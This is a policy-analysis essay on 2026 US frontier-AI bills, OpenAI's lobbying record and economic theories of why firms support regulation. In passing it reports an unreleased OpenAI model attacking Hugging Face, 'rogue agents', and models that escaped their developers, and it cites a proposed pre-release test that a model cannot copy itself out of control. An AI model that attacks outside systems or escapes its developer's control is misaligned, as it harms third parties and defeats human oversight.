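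By then the election had changed what Congress might accept. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) reports that Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate. On November 19, Trahan released an outline of a new FRONTIER Act that would override only state laws weaker than the federal one (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026). The act would also add disclosure and audit duties for AI that helps build its successors. Obernolte has not signed on to it, although Trahan says they are still talking.

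Representatives Sara Jacobs, Don Beyer and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, released an outline of the SAFE AI Act the same day. Jacobs described it as "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). On December 3, Senator Adam Schiff of California introduced the MONITOR Act, which would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

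*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the SAFE AI Act as the toughest of the three bills. Government evaluators would work inside the labs and test models before anyone used them, even internally. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the government could limit how fast a lab's capabilities grew. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against other people. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the act would not take effect for 18 months.

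Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat who joins the House leadership in January, hopes to pass a narrower bill before then. His AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown, a power that Anthropic's October draft would have denied to every department. Lieu's bill covers only systems that companies offer to others, so it would probably not have covered the unreleased OpenAI model that attacked Hugging Face.

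No leading lab appears to have endorsed or opposed the revised FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act or the SAFE AI Act by December 4, and Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator seem to have been silent too. OpenAI had given the FRONTIER Act partial support. The silence means little so far, since Schiff's bill was a day old, but the companies' earlier positions suggest where some of them might object:

| Company | Likely difficulty with the new bills |
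|---|---|
| Anthropic | Emergency orders that take effect before a judge has ruled |
| Google | Government approval in place of a developer's own certification |
| Meta | Any compulsory review before release |
| Andreessen Horowitz | All three bills, because they regulate how companies develop models |

The MONITOR Act should suit Microsoft better than most, if the company still wants the licenses it proposed in 2023. The SAFE AI Act is the closest to what Amodei proposed in November, with testers inside the labs and limits on the speed of development. It would also give the Commerce Department more power over Anthropic than the July version of the FRONTIER Act would, which the company had tried to weaken with its own draft.

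None of these bills is close to becoming law. Even in the new Senate, Democrats will need at least four Republican votes to reach 60, and Trump could veto whatever passes. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported that it was unclear how much oversight the companies would accept. Meanwhile, Hashim and colleagues reported that the White House has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by December 31.

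## OpenAI's calls for regulation and its record on bills

Since 2023, OpenAI has asked for AI regulation and has also opposed or tried to replace several bills that would have regulated it. Sam Altman told senators in May 2023 that a federal agency should license powerful models. Two years later he told another Senate committee that mandatory vetting before release would be "disastrous." In 2026 OpenAI endorsed state safety laws, a year after asking the White House to protect it from such laws. Critics call this hypocrisy, while OpenAI says it has always wanted a national standard and has changed its mind about some bills as models improved.

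### The EU AI Act and the licensing proposal

OpenAI was lobbying on AI regulation before Altman became known for requesting it. In June 2022, three of its staff met European Commission officials to discuss the draft AI Act, and in September the company sent officials a seven-page white paper. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) describes records of these contacts, which TIME obtained through freedom-of-information requests.

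The draft reserved its strictest duties, such as human oversight, for "high risk" AI systems. OpenAI argued that a general-purpose model like GPT-3 was not high-risk in itself, although customers might use it in high-risk ways. It asked officials to drop an amendment covering systems whose text or images people could mistake for human work, and to rely on labeling instead. It also wanted to exempt minor uses in hiring and education, such as drafting exam questions for a person to check, and to let developers make safety updates without waiting for a long assessment.

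In June 2023 the European Parliament approved a version without the amendment and with a shorter list of duties for the makers of large general-purpose models. "They got what they asked for," Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights told TIME. But Microsoft and Google had also lobbied for lighter duties on general-purpose models, so it is hard to tell how much OpenAI achieved by itself.

Some of these requests were sensible, since a rule that delays safety fixes could do harm. But OpenAI proposed little to replace the duties it opposed. A Commission source told Perrigo that OpenAI's staff at the June meeting never said what good regulation would look like. The white paper described the company's own precautions at length, and Daniel Leufer of the digital-rights group Access Now summed up its message as "trust us to self-regulate."

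Altman made a much bolder proposal to a Senate subcommittee on May 16, 2023. *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (Altman, 2023) recommended "licensing or registration requirements" for developing and releasing models above some threshold of capability. Developers would test these models before release, bring in outside testers and publish the results. Registration would be far milder, because a registry only records what developers are doing. But when Senator John Kennedy asked what rules he would write, Altman chose licensing, with a new agency that could grant a license and "take that license away" (O'Brien, 2023, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman testifies before Senate Judiciary Committee*). He also wanted independent audits, and tests that a model would have to pass before release, such as a test that it could not copy itself out of its developer's control.

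Altman impressed the senators. Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, called him "night and day compared to other CEOs," according to Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI*. The article argued that the licensing idea was not ready to become law. IBM's Christina Montgomery told the same hearing that Congress should regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*). OpenAI's earlier white paper for the EU was closer to Montgomery's view than to Altman's.

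Altman may have changed his mind in the eight months between the white paper and the hearing, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4. But later in May he told reporters in London that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply with the AI Act, a threat he soon withdrew.

### The March 2025 request to the White House

OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047 in August 2024 because it wanted federal rules. In March 2025, it had a chance to propose those rules to a new administration. Lehane (2025), writing for the company, suggested that AI companies let a federal office test their models and learn about the risks on a "purely voluntary and optional basis." In return, the companies would get protection from liability and relief from the 781 AI bills that state legislators had already introduced that year.

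Lehane cited SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed six months earlier, as an example of the state rules he wanted to override. He argued that such laws help China because states can enforce them more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones. In an interview reported by Insurance Journal (2025), he suggested that the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, could run the voluntary reviews.

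Fortune (2025) contrasted the proposal with Altman's many earlier calls for regulation. Altman had asked for mandatory duties for large developers, whereas Lehane was now offering voluntary cooperation in exchange for a reward. The proposal contained no binding federal safety rule to replace the state laws.

Altman returned to the Senate on May 8, 2025, and rejected compulsory vetting before release. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, describes what he rejected as a requirement for developers to vet their own systems, while Tech Brew (2025) describes it as a requirement for prior government approval. Altman had recommended both requirements in 2023. Asked about having a federal agency set technical standards, he replied, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful."

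### Reverse federalism

The Senate struck the moratorium on state AI laws that July, and California and New York then passed safety laws, so OpenAI needed another way to get uniform rules. Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy* reported in May 2026 that Lehane was lobbying state by state for safety laws "that the industry can live with." He called the strategy reverse federalism. Several large states would pass nearly identical laws that together would work as a national standard, which Congress would later write into federal law.

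OpenAI set out its position in three documents that summer. In its Public Policy Agenda of June 3, OpenAI (2026) supported SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, and said Congress should override state laws on frontier safety once a comprehensive federal framework was in place. This was a large change from 2025, when the company wanted states to give way to a voluntary scheme.

A day earlier, OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) had described that framework in more detail. Developers would have to submit the most capable models to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation for evaluation before public release. Large developers would also need yearly compliance audits and periodic technical assessments by outsiders the center had certified. But the center would only recommend changes, and the developer would decide whether to release the model. If the center missed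 its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

Pielemeier and colleagues found no stated OpenAI view on whether the center should be able to halt a release, because they compared only the agenda and a later essay. In the blueprint, OpenAI says the center's role is "not to approve or block deployments." Altman made the same case in Washington that week, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's Altman to urge US lawmakers not to require AI model approvals* (2026). thezvi, in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, quoted a complaint that OpenAI did not explain what should happen if testers found a model too dangerous to release. The developer would have to publish the findings and its response, which might embarrass it into holding the model back.

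Another weakness is the order of the steps. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) read the blueprint closely and warned that preemption might come before the federal safeguards existed. OpenAI's plan makes this a real possibility because it would delay compulsory evaluations until the center had enough expertise and capacity, and Congress could override state laws long before then.

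In the third document, an essay of July 15, Lehane wrote that every state law should contain a safety framework with published risk assessments, incident reports and independent audits. He warned that adding more would risk "policy creep." He also argued that states should not conduct highly technical reviews, which he thought federal experts with access to classified systems could do better.

Lehane made that argument nine days before the Massachusetts Senate voted for outside evaluations every 120 days, so OpenAI's later opposition was consistent with a principle it had already stated. But the principle only partly applies to the bill, because private evaluators would do the reviews and Massachusetts would not need its own experts.

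Gizmodo described the state campaign as an attempt to influence the referees after efforts to ban state laws had failed. That fairly describes how the campaign began, but the Illinois law went further than the laws OpenAI was supposedly matching. Even Nathan Calvin, whom OpenAI had subpoenaed during the fight over SB 53, told Politico that he was pleasantly surprised by OpenAI's endorsement of mandatory audits.

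### Partial support for the FRONTIER Act

In a post on September 9, 2026, Lehane called for mandatory national safety requirements and urged Congress to act before it adjourned. He also endorsed four California bills that legislators had passed, and acknowledged that OpenAI had not backed some of them before. He wrote that OpenAI had reconsidered because of "the recent jump in capabilities."

Later that month Lehane told lawmakers in Washington that OpenAI supported the FRONTIER Act's outside reviews of the largest developers' safeguards. According to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, this was the first federal mandate for third-party assessment that the company had supported. A spokesperson said OpenAI had not endorsed the whole bill.

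The reviews that CBS calls audits are closer to the independent evaluations that OpenAI opposed in Massachusetts. The main difference is that the federal government would license the reviewers and set the standards. The July version of the act would also have preempted new state audit duties, so supporting it was consistent with opposing the Massachusetts provision.

The Commerce Secretary's power to halt a model in an emergency conflicts with OpenAI's blueprint more than any other part of the act does. This may be one reason the company did not fully endorse the act.

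### The record, bill by bill

| Date | Bill | Principle OpenAI stated | Position on the text | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–2023 | EU AI Act | AI should be safe and useful | Asked for narrower "high risk" rules | A general-purpose model is not high-risk in itself |
| August 2024 | California SB 1047 | Washington should regulate frontier AI | Opposed | National security, and a patchwork of state laws |
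| May 2025 | Federal moratorium on state AI laws | One federal framework | Altman was willing to block state laws first | Fifty sets of rules would be hard to follow |
| August 2025 | California SB 53 | State rules should match federal and international ones | Asked to substitute federal or EU compliance | Avoiding separate state requirements |
| December 2025 | New York RAISE Act | Federal law is preferable | Welcomed the softened final version | It showed that California's approach could spread (given in 2026) |
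| April 2026 | Illinois SB 3444 | State rules should be consistent | Supported, then disowned the liability shield | It would help align state and national standards |
| May 2026 | Illinois SB 315 | Reverse federalism | Endorsed, including audits | It could form part of a national baseline |
| Summer 2026 | Massachusetts Senate bill | States should not run technical reviews | Backed the yearly audit, opposed evaluations every 120 days | Confusion, and delays to security tools |
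| September 2026 | California SB 813 (assessors) | States should act until Congress does | Endorsed after passage | It would help build a national assessment system |
| September 2026 | California AB 1405 (auditors) | Same | Endorsed after passage | Auditors should be independent and accountable |
| September 2026 | California SB 1119 (children's chatbot use) | Same | Endorsed around final passage | It builds on OpenAI's own protections for teenagers |
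| September 2026 | California AB 1864 (gene synthesis) | Same | Endorsed after passage | It adds a physical barrier to biological attacks |
| September 2026 | Federal FRONTIER Act | National safety rules should be mandatory | Backed outside reviews, not the whole bill | Voluntary commitments are not enough |

In his September post, Lehane listed SB 53 among the laws that OpenAI "has supported." This description is accurate for 2026 but misleading for 2025, when legislators were still writing the bill and OpenAI asked Newsom for a way around its requirements.

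### Whether the calls were insincere

Critics can make a strong case that OpenAI praised regulation in general but resisted specific proposals. Tech Policy Press described the company's 2026 paper *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age* as reputation management. Another article there noted that OpenAI was proposing audits and incident reporting after urging Newsom to veto SB 1047, which contained both. Tech Policy Press added that the bill would also have created a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups, much like the broad access to AI that OpenAI now recommended.

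In the March 2025 submission, Lehane asked the White House for liability protection in return for much the same kind of cooperation with federal testers that could qualify a developer for the liability shield in Illinois's SB 3444. That request undercuts OpenAI's later claim that it had been silent on the shield. OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint rejected "blanket safe harbors," so the company may have changed its mind about liability.

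However, insincerity doesn't explain well what Altman said in 2025. If he had called for regulation only to look responsible, the Senate hearing in May was an obvious place to repeat the call. Instead he told senators that even federal technical standards were unnecessary. That spring, both his public statements and his company's lobbying opposed binding rules.

It also explains the 2026 endorsements poorly. Supporting the compliance audits in SB 315 was a fairly small concession, but the reviews in the FRONTIER Act would be a larger one, because outsiders could find OpenAI's safeguards inadequate. OpenAI may have backed the act because it was unlikely to pass soon and because the company needed to repair its image after the breach of Hugging Face, but neither reason required it to single out the reviews for support.

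### Whether OpenAI wanted one national rule

OpenAI's best defense is that asking for regulation did not commit it to supporting every bill. Altman asked Congress for a federal regulator, and none of the bills OpenAI opposed would have created one. SB 1047 was a state bill about risks the company considered national. SB 53 would have added duties for a developer that had already accepted the EU's code of practice. When Congress remained deadlocked, OpenAI helped states pass matching laws that Congress could copy, and accepted audits of its own conduct in the process. It also asked for exemptions for small developers, which a company trying to shut out start-ups would not do. It openly listed willingness to update its positions among its principles, and admitted in September that its positions had changed.

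This explains much of OpenAI's record, including the apparent contradiction between its positions in Massachusetts and on the FRONTIER Act. OpenAI accepted demanding outside reviews under a federal standard and resisted them under a state one, as it had said it would. Tech Policy Press conceded that a sympathetic reader could explain OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047 the same way.

OpenAI objected to the requirements of the EU's AI Act even though it was a single law for the whole EU, so a preference for one rule does not explain the company's lobbying there. Having uniform rules also did not require a liability shield, or an Illinois audit that California and New York had not imposed. SB 813 and AB 1405 gave California its own system for approving auditors, though Lehane hoped this would be a step toward a national one.

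The defense that OpenAI cared only about having one national rule is weakest for the spring of 2025. OpenAI could have asked a new administration and a Senate committee for the federal regulator that Altman had wanted. It asked for voluntary cooperation instead, and Altman argued against compulsory vetting.

### Whether its views changed

Changes in OpenAI's circumstances may have turned it against licensing. By May 2025 ChatGPT had more than 500 million weekly users, by Altman's count, so a delayed release could cost the company far more than in 2023. The administration also disliked regulation, and OpenAI had warned in its March submission that the Chinese lab DeepSeek had narrowed America's lead. Business growth cannot explain why OpenAI accepted more outside scrutiny in 2026, when it had at least as much to lose from a delay.

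Staff pressure and safety incidents may explain more of that second change. OpenAI endorsed SB 315 and disowned the liability shield in May 2026, as employees were confronting Lehane over the company's lobbying and Greg Brockman's donations to Leading the Future. The breach of Hugging Face came too late to have caused either decision, but it could have affected Altman's statement on July 29 that he supported legislation to slow AI development. Semafor's *Altman says he supports AI regulation* (2026) attributed the change to the company's rogue agents. He told reporters he had not discussed specific proposals with lawmakers, according to PYMNTS's *Sam Altman Voices Support for Federal AI Guardrails During DC Visit*, so his statement committed him to very little.

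Explaining changes of position by events is risky, because important events are so frequent in AI that almost any change can be matched to one afterward. Events also do not explain the positions OpenAI kept. It wanted federal law to override state frontier-safety rules both before and after the breach, and it opposed the Massachusetts evaluations even after its own models had escaped.

OpenAI seems to have consistently preferred federal to state rules, but changed its view of how much compulsory scrutiny it should accept. Altman asked for a great deal of scrutiny in 2023, OpenAI wanted almost none in early 2025, and by September 2026 it was willing to let federally licensed outsiders judge its safeguards. It has not renewed the 2023 call for a licensing agency. Lehane wrote in September that governments should set safety thresholds for when development should slow or stop, but the plan Altman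 and Brockman published in November left the thresholds to agreement among the labs.

Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act could test these explanations once OpenAI takes a position on it. The act would require federal approval before release, much as Altman proposed in 2023, and would leave stronger state laws in place. If OpenAI objects only to keeping those state laws, that would support its claim to want a single national rule. Objecting to the approval requirement itself would be a departure from Altman's proposal that the company would have to explain.

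## What explains which firms support a bill

OpenAI's record is hard to explain by itself because several things about the company changed at once, but comparing it with other companies helps a little. The table gives the public positions of eight actors on nine proposals, and a dash means no public position on record. "Partial" covers guarded approval or support for only part of a proposal. Supporters of the moratorium and Illinois's SB 3444 were asking for lighter rules.

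| Proposal | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta | Microsoft | xAI or Musk | Andreessen Horowitz | Open-weight groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Partial | Opposed | Opposed | Opposed | – | Support | Opposed | Opposed |
| Federal moratorium | Opposed | Partial | Support | Support | Support | – | Support | – |
| California SB 53 | Support | Opposed | – | Partial | – | – | Opposed | – |
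| New York RAISE Act | Neutral, then support | Support | – | – | – | – | Opposed | – |
| Illinois SB 3444 (liability shield) | Opposed | Support, then disowned the shield | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Illinois SB 315 | Support | Support | – | – | – | – | Opposed | – |
| Massachusetts evaluations | Support | Opposed | Opposed | – | – | – | – | – |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Support | Support | – | – | – | – | – | – |
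| Federal FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | – | Partial | – | – | – | – | – | – |

Some of these marks are judgment calls. OpenAI never formally opposed SB 53, but it asked for a substitute that would have left it with no separate duties to California. Google and Meta registered their positions on SB 1047 before the August 2024 amendments. Mozilla and Hugging Face asked for changes, while the AI Alliance objected outright. Musk and Marc Andreessen spoke as individuals. Andreessen Horowitz opposed the RAISE Act and SB 315 through groups it backs.

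More than half of the table is blank. Of the 31 positions on record, 17 belong to Anthropic and OpenAI.

### Three theories from economics

The usual accusation in these disputes, which LeCun, Ng and Sacks all made, is regulatory capture. Its classic source is Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), although Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that he never used the phrase there. Stigler thought industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit. He argued that they prefer rules that keep competitors out to cash subsidies, which attract new competitors who then share the money. His examples include the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not let any new major airline start since the board's creation in 1938.

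In AI policy, a licensing scheme comes closest to that kind of control over entry.

Stigler also found that politics tends to favor small companies. When the US government limited oil imports, the smallest refiners got quotas worth 11.4 percent of the oil they processed, while the largest got 3.8 percent. The start-up exemptions in AI bills seem to favor small companies in a similar way. So even on Stigler's account, established companies rarely get exactly the rules they want.

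A rule can also help established companies without being a bad rule. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarizes the economist Sam Peltzman's milder version of the theory. Requiring proof that drugs are safe costs small innovators more than large firms, and the Dodd-Frank banking law led many smaller banks to leave the market. Andreessen used Dodd-Frank to argue that this kind of regulation fails, but Peltzman's point allows for a law that protects the public and also hurts small firms.

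In *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983), Salop and Scheffman described how a company can profit from a measure that raises its own costs if the measure raises its rivals' costs by more, because the rivals then cut output and the market price goes up. The company gains immediately, even if its rivals stay in business. Hviid and Olczak, in *Raising rivals fixed costs*, note that this literature traditionally dealt with variable costs, which rise with each unit sold. Writing a safety plan is mostly a fixed cost, which gives a rival little reason to raise its prices. Requiring a plan therefore helps the rival's competitors mainly if the cost drives the rival out of the market or discourages others from entering.

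The third idea, about alliances, comes from Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), which explains why groups with nothing else in common support the same law. Andreessen took the Baptists and bootleggers in his 2023 essay from this article, though in Yandle's example the law closed bars and liquor stores only on Sundays. Yandle, then executive director of the Federal Trade Commission, had reviewed proposed regulations in the 1970s and expected industry to welcome his attempts to remove costly ones, but some companies were afraid he would succeed.

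Yandle's Baptists, who supported regulation on moral grounds, and his bootleggers, who profited from it, were different people, so their motives were fairly easy to tell apart. Anthropic would have to be both at once, and the theory has no way to measure how much each motive contributes to its support for a bill.

### An illustration of compliance costs

Suppose a safety law exempts companies with revenue below $500 million and costs every other developer $10 million a year for staff, reports and audits, regardless of size. These figures are hypothetical.

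| Company | Annual revenue | Compliance cost | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exempt start-up | $20 million | None | 0 |
| Firm just above the threshold | $520 million | $10 million | 1.9 percent |
| Very large firm | $50 billion | $10 million | 0.02 percent |

The start-up would spend half its revenue on compliance if it were not exempt. Under the exemption, the firm just above the threshold has the most reason to object, because its compliance costs as a share of revenue are about 96 times those of the very large firm. A law like this could help the largest companies compete against medium-sized ones, but a cost of 2 percent of revenue is unlikely to drive many medium-sized companies out of the market.

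A different threshold can bring some start-ups back under a bill's requirements. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes the $1 billion research-spending threshold in Anthropic's June framework. Under that threshold, a lab with $50 million in revenue and $1.2 billion in research spending would pay $10 million, which is 20 percent of its revenue but less than 1 percent of its research spending.

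Some costs do grow with the size of the company. If a government order delayed a release and cost each firm 2 percent of its annual revenue, the very large firm would lose $1 billion, or 100 times its compliance cost. It could sensibly accept a duty to publish plans but fight hard against a government power to block model releases.

### Commercial advantage

A company's commercial interests predict fairly well which duties it resists. OpenAI backed an Illinois bill that would have shielded it from lawsuits. Google opposed outside evaluations in Massachusetts and would rather certify its own models. Anthropic's support for SB 53 also fits this pattern, since the company already published much of what the law requires.

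The theory that firms support regulation to raise their rivals' costs explains their positions much less well. It predicts that Google and Microsoft would be the keenest supporters of safety laws, because they could easily absorb a fixed compliance cost. But Google opposed SB 1047 unless amended, and lobbyists for both companies reportedly pressed for the moratorium. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which is wary of a central AI regulator, observes that large technology firms have often exploited existing regulations rather than sought new barriers to entry.

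OpenAI and Anthropic make money in much the same way, so their business models don't explain why they took different positions on five of the eight proposals on which both have a record.

Anthropic's October draft of a federal bill would protect the company's sales by barring state courts from suspending a model. But the draft kept state common law on liability, according to a reply from Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. A company that cared only about protecting itself would presumably have asked for a liability shield too.

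### Open weights and investors' portfolios

Meta's practice of publishing its model weights helps explain why it responded more mildly to SB 53, which has no shutdown duty, than to SB 1047. But OpenAI and Google also opposed SB 1047, and they sell mostly closed models.

Meta's later record also counts against this explanation. The company no longer publishes the weights of its leading models, so it should have less reason to oppose a check before release, but Mark Zuckerberg still rejects one. Pielemeier and colleagues found that his policy program also contains little on transparency reporting, which is no harder for open developers than for closed ones.

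Andreessen Horowitz's investments explain its opposition to SB 1047, which might have applied to some of its better-funded start-ups. They don't explain its opposition to SB 53 and SB 315 as well, because those bills exempt nearly all start-ups from their main duties.

Andreessen Horowitz might object to the laws because venture investors make most of their money from the few start-ups that become very large, and these would eventually cross any threshold. That is a reasonable explanation for why the firm dislikes the laws, but a weak one for why it fights them so hard, because a company with $500 million in revenue can afford a safety plan. The firm's stake in OpenAI doesn't explain its opposition either, since OpenAI endorsed SB 315 while a coalition backed by the firm was opposing it.

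### Founders' beliefs and staff pressure

Founders' beliefs fit several cases that financial interests do not. Musk endorsed SB 1047 although it would have applied to xAI. Before any of these bills existed, Andreessen had dismissed the danger of AI deciding to kill people, and someone who thinks that danger is imaginary has little reason to accept even a cheap precaution. His view explains his firm's opposition to SB 53 better than its portfolio does.

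Explaining a firm's support for a bill by its founders' beliefs is circular if the evidence for those beliefs is the bills they support. Evidence from before a founder had a company to protect is more useful. For example, Dario Amodei and Jack Clark wrote about a badly trained boat-racing program in 2016, years before they had a commercial interest in Anthropic.

Executives' beliefs predict their firms' positions less well over time. Altman asked for licensing in 2023 and called compulsory vetting disastrous two years later. In May 2026 Musk, a longtime advocate of AI regulation, objected even to a voluntary review of models. Either man may have changed his mind, but explaining every reversal that way does little to predict which bills a firm will support.

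Staff pressure has one good case, OpenAI's change of course in Illinois in May 2026, though bad publicity was pushing the same way.

Elsewhere, dissent had no visible effect on the companies' positions. The lab employees' letter supporting SB 1047 did not persuade OpenAI, Google or Meta to support the bill. Hundreds of OpenAI employees signed the Pacing the Frontier petition in July 2026, shortly before the company opposed the Massachusetts evaluations. In October, thezvi urged Anthropic's staff, in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, to look into the draft bill and ask questions. Within days, Cimino promised changes, but outside critics were already attacking the bill, and there is no public evidence that employees forced him to act.

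### Relations with the administration

Anthropic's draft bill required a judge's order to halt a model and, as CNA reported, explicitly barred departments other than Commerce from suspending one. The company's bad relations with the Trump administration probably help explain both provisions.

Those relations cannot explain why Anthropic supported regulation in the first place. It opposed the moratorium in June 2025 and endorsed SB 53 that September, before Sacks accused it of regulatory capture, and those positions helped cause the quarrel.

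Political alignment with the White House also explains OpenAI's positions poorly. OpenAI's president donated heavily to Trump's super PAC, and in March 2025 the company asked for a voluntary arrangement, which a deregulating White House might like. But a year later, with Trump still in office, OpenAI endorsed Illinois's audits.

### What larger studies have found

Several researchers have studied more companies than the table covers, but they mostly examined what those companies told the federal government. *The People Have Spoken* (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, 2025) is the most relevant study. In February 2025 the White House invited comments on its AI Action Plan, and later published 10,068 of them. Carvão and colleagues used a language model to label each comment with a type of organization and one or two of six outlooks, such as "accelerationist" or "safety advocate". In an initial comparison,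 a second model's labels matched for about 99 percent of the organization types but only about 85 percent of the outlooks. Carvão and colleagues also read 45 submissions closely, including 16 from large technology companies and four from venture investors.

Researchers found that investors were the most hostile to regulation. OpenAI, Meta and Amazon mainly wanted speed, while Microsoft and IBM put more emphasis on trust and voluntary standards. Anthropic was the main exception, asking for compulsory tests if there was evidence that models posed critical national security risks. IBM and Meta praised open models, while Anthropic wanted export restrictions on some model weights.

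This supports the idea that Anthropic's position came before its quarrel with the White House. It is weaker evidence about motives, because the companies were writing to an administration that had just announced it wanted to remove barriers to AI, and they had reason to say what it wanted to hear. Companies labeled as safety advocates can also be acting out of self-interest. Intel, which makes hardware, counts as a safety advocate largely because it recommended security features built into hardware.

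For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews about regulatory capture in early 2024 with experts from government, universities and civil society. They did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models. Most of the experts worried that industry influence would produce weak rules or none, nearly the opposite of Andreessen's fear, but most also thought US policy had not yet been captured. In 15 of the 17 interviews, experts named agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems policymakers consider, as a channel for industry influence.

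Wei and colleagues define capture more broadly than Stigler's classic case, to include any industry influence that produces a policy against the public interest. By that definition, lobbying for the moratorium could be as much an attempt at capture as lobbying for a license. They also question whether some accusations of capture, including Andreessen's and LeCun's, are sincere, because the accusations serve the accusers' interests.

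Companies might also capture regulators by swamping them with technical evidence that nobody else can check. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, tested for this in 2,664 comments on 40 federal requests about AI, using a language model to extract the sources each one cited. Businesses cited fewer sources than every group except individuals. At equal length, comments from universities and civil society groups had more than twice as many citations as those from businesses. Trade associations cited far more legal and government sources than companies did, and Tran and colleagues suggest that companies leave the formal argument to their associations. The study gives little support to the idea that companies capture regulators through written comments alone. It can't rule out influence through private meetings or campaign money, and it covers businesses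 of every kind.

Other studies are less help in explaining why companies disagree, because they look for shared techniques or assumptions. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, by Birhane, Angius and colleagues, searched news coverage of major AI events for the industry's methods of influence and identified 27 patterns, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) analyzed six Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024 for assumptions that witnesses shared.

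Lobbying totals don't show which bills the money was spent to support or oppose. The campaign group Issue One counted $36 million in lobbying spending by eight large technology companies in 2025 before Trump released his AI plan that July. Meta spent the most, at $13.8 million, and OpenAI's spending rose 44 percent from a year earlier, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *USA AI action plan raises concerns over people rights amid regulatory rollback*.

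### How far so few cases can separate the causes

Stigler tested his theory on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Railroads wanted low limits where trucks competed with them most, and farmers who owned trucks wanted high ones. Across the 48 states, his three explanatory variables together accounted for about half of the variation in the limits for four-wheel trucks.

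Eight actors are too few to show which of six explanations accounts for firms' support, especially when the explanations overlap. Anthropic sells closed models, has founders who worried about AI before founding it, employs people who donate to the same side, and has fought with the administration. Any of these could account for much of its record of endorsements. Andreessen Horowitz's investments and its founders' opinions also favor the same position on almost every bill.

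The sample is biased as well. It consists mostly of bills that companies chose to comment on. It leaves out proposals that lobbyists stopped before a legislator filed them, and laws such as Connecticut's 2026 pilot program for up to five outside evaluators, which *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) describes. Some companies also gave up almost nothing by endorsing a bill, because they did so after it had passed.

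The August 2024 amendments to SB 1047 offer slightly better evidence of why firms support a bill, since they partly won over Anthropic while Andreessen Horowitz still opposed the bill. But they don't show whether Anthropic cared about the bill's details because of safety or cost.

The evidence is more useful for ruling out simple explanations than for establishing the correct one. Hostility from the White House did not make Anthropic favor regulation, and protecting small start-ups from compliance costs cannot be Andreessen Horowitz's only reason for opposing bills that exempt them. A desire to burden smaller rivals also poorly explains the largest companies' positions, since they mostly resisted the laws. Anthropic's beliefs are much harder to separate from its commercial interests, because both have usually given it reason to support the same bills. The two would conflict over a bill that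 let emergency shutdown orders take effect before a judge had ruled, such as the SAFE AI Act. Anthropic's position on that bill, if it takes one, would help distinguish between them.

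## How the splits changed coalitions and the claim that industry opposes regulation

AI companies often communicate with legislators through trade associations, so a legislator can hear that "the tech industry" opposes a bill even when some of the companies it would regulate support it.

### How associations speak for divided members

TechNet calls itself "the Voice of American Innovation" and lobbies Congress and state governments for its members, according to TechNet's *Our Story*. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) calls itself "a unified voice for the digital sector." By contrast, the Chamber of Progress, which Amazon, Google and Meta have helped fund, says its corporate partners have no vote or veto over its positions and that it doesn't speak for any of them individually. This disclaimer appears at the end of its press release *Tech agrees to internal and external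 testing prior to releasing AI systems*, whose title suggests that the whole industry had agreed.

Several associations have taken positions that at least one member publicly contradicted:

| Association | AI companies among its members or funders | Position | Company that differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| TechNet | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI | Opposed SB 53 unless amended; objected to the audits in Illinois's SB 315 | Anthropic endorsed both bills; OpenAI endorsed SB 315 |
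| CCIA | Amazon, Google, Meta | Same as TechNet on both bills | Meta called SB 53 a step in the right direction, after passage |
| Chamber of Progress | Amazon, Google, Meta | Opposed SB 53; objected to the audits in SB 315 | Meta, as above |
| Business Software Alliance | Microsoft, OpenAI | Opposed California's SB 813 | OpenAI endorsed it |
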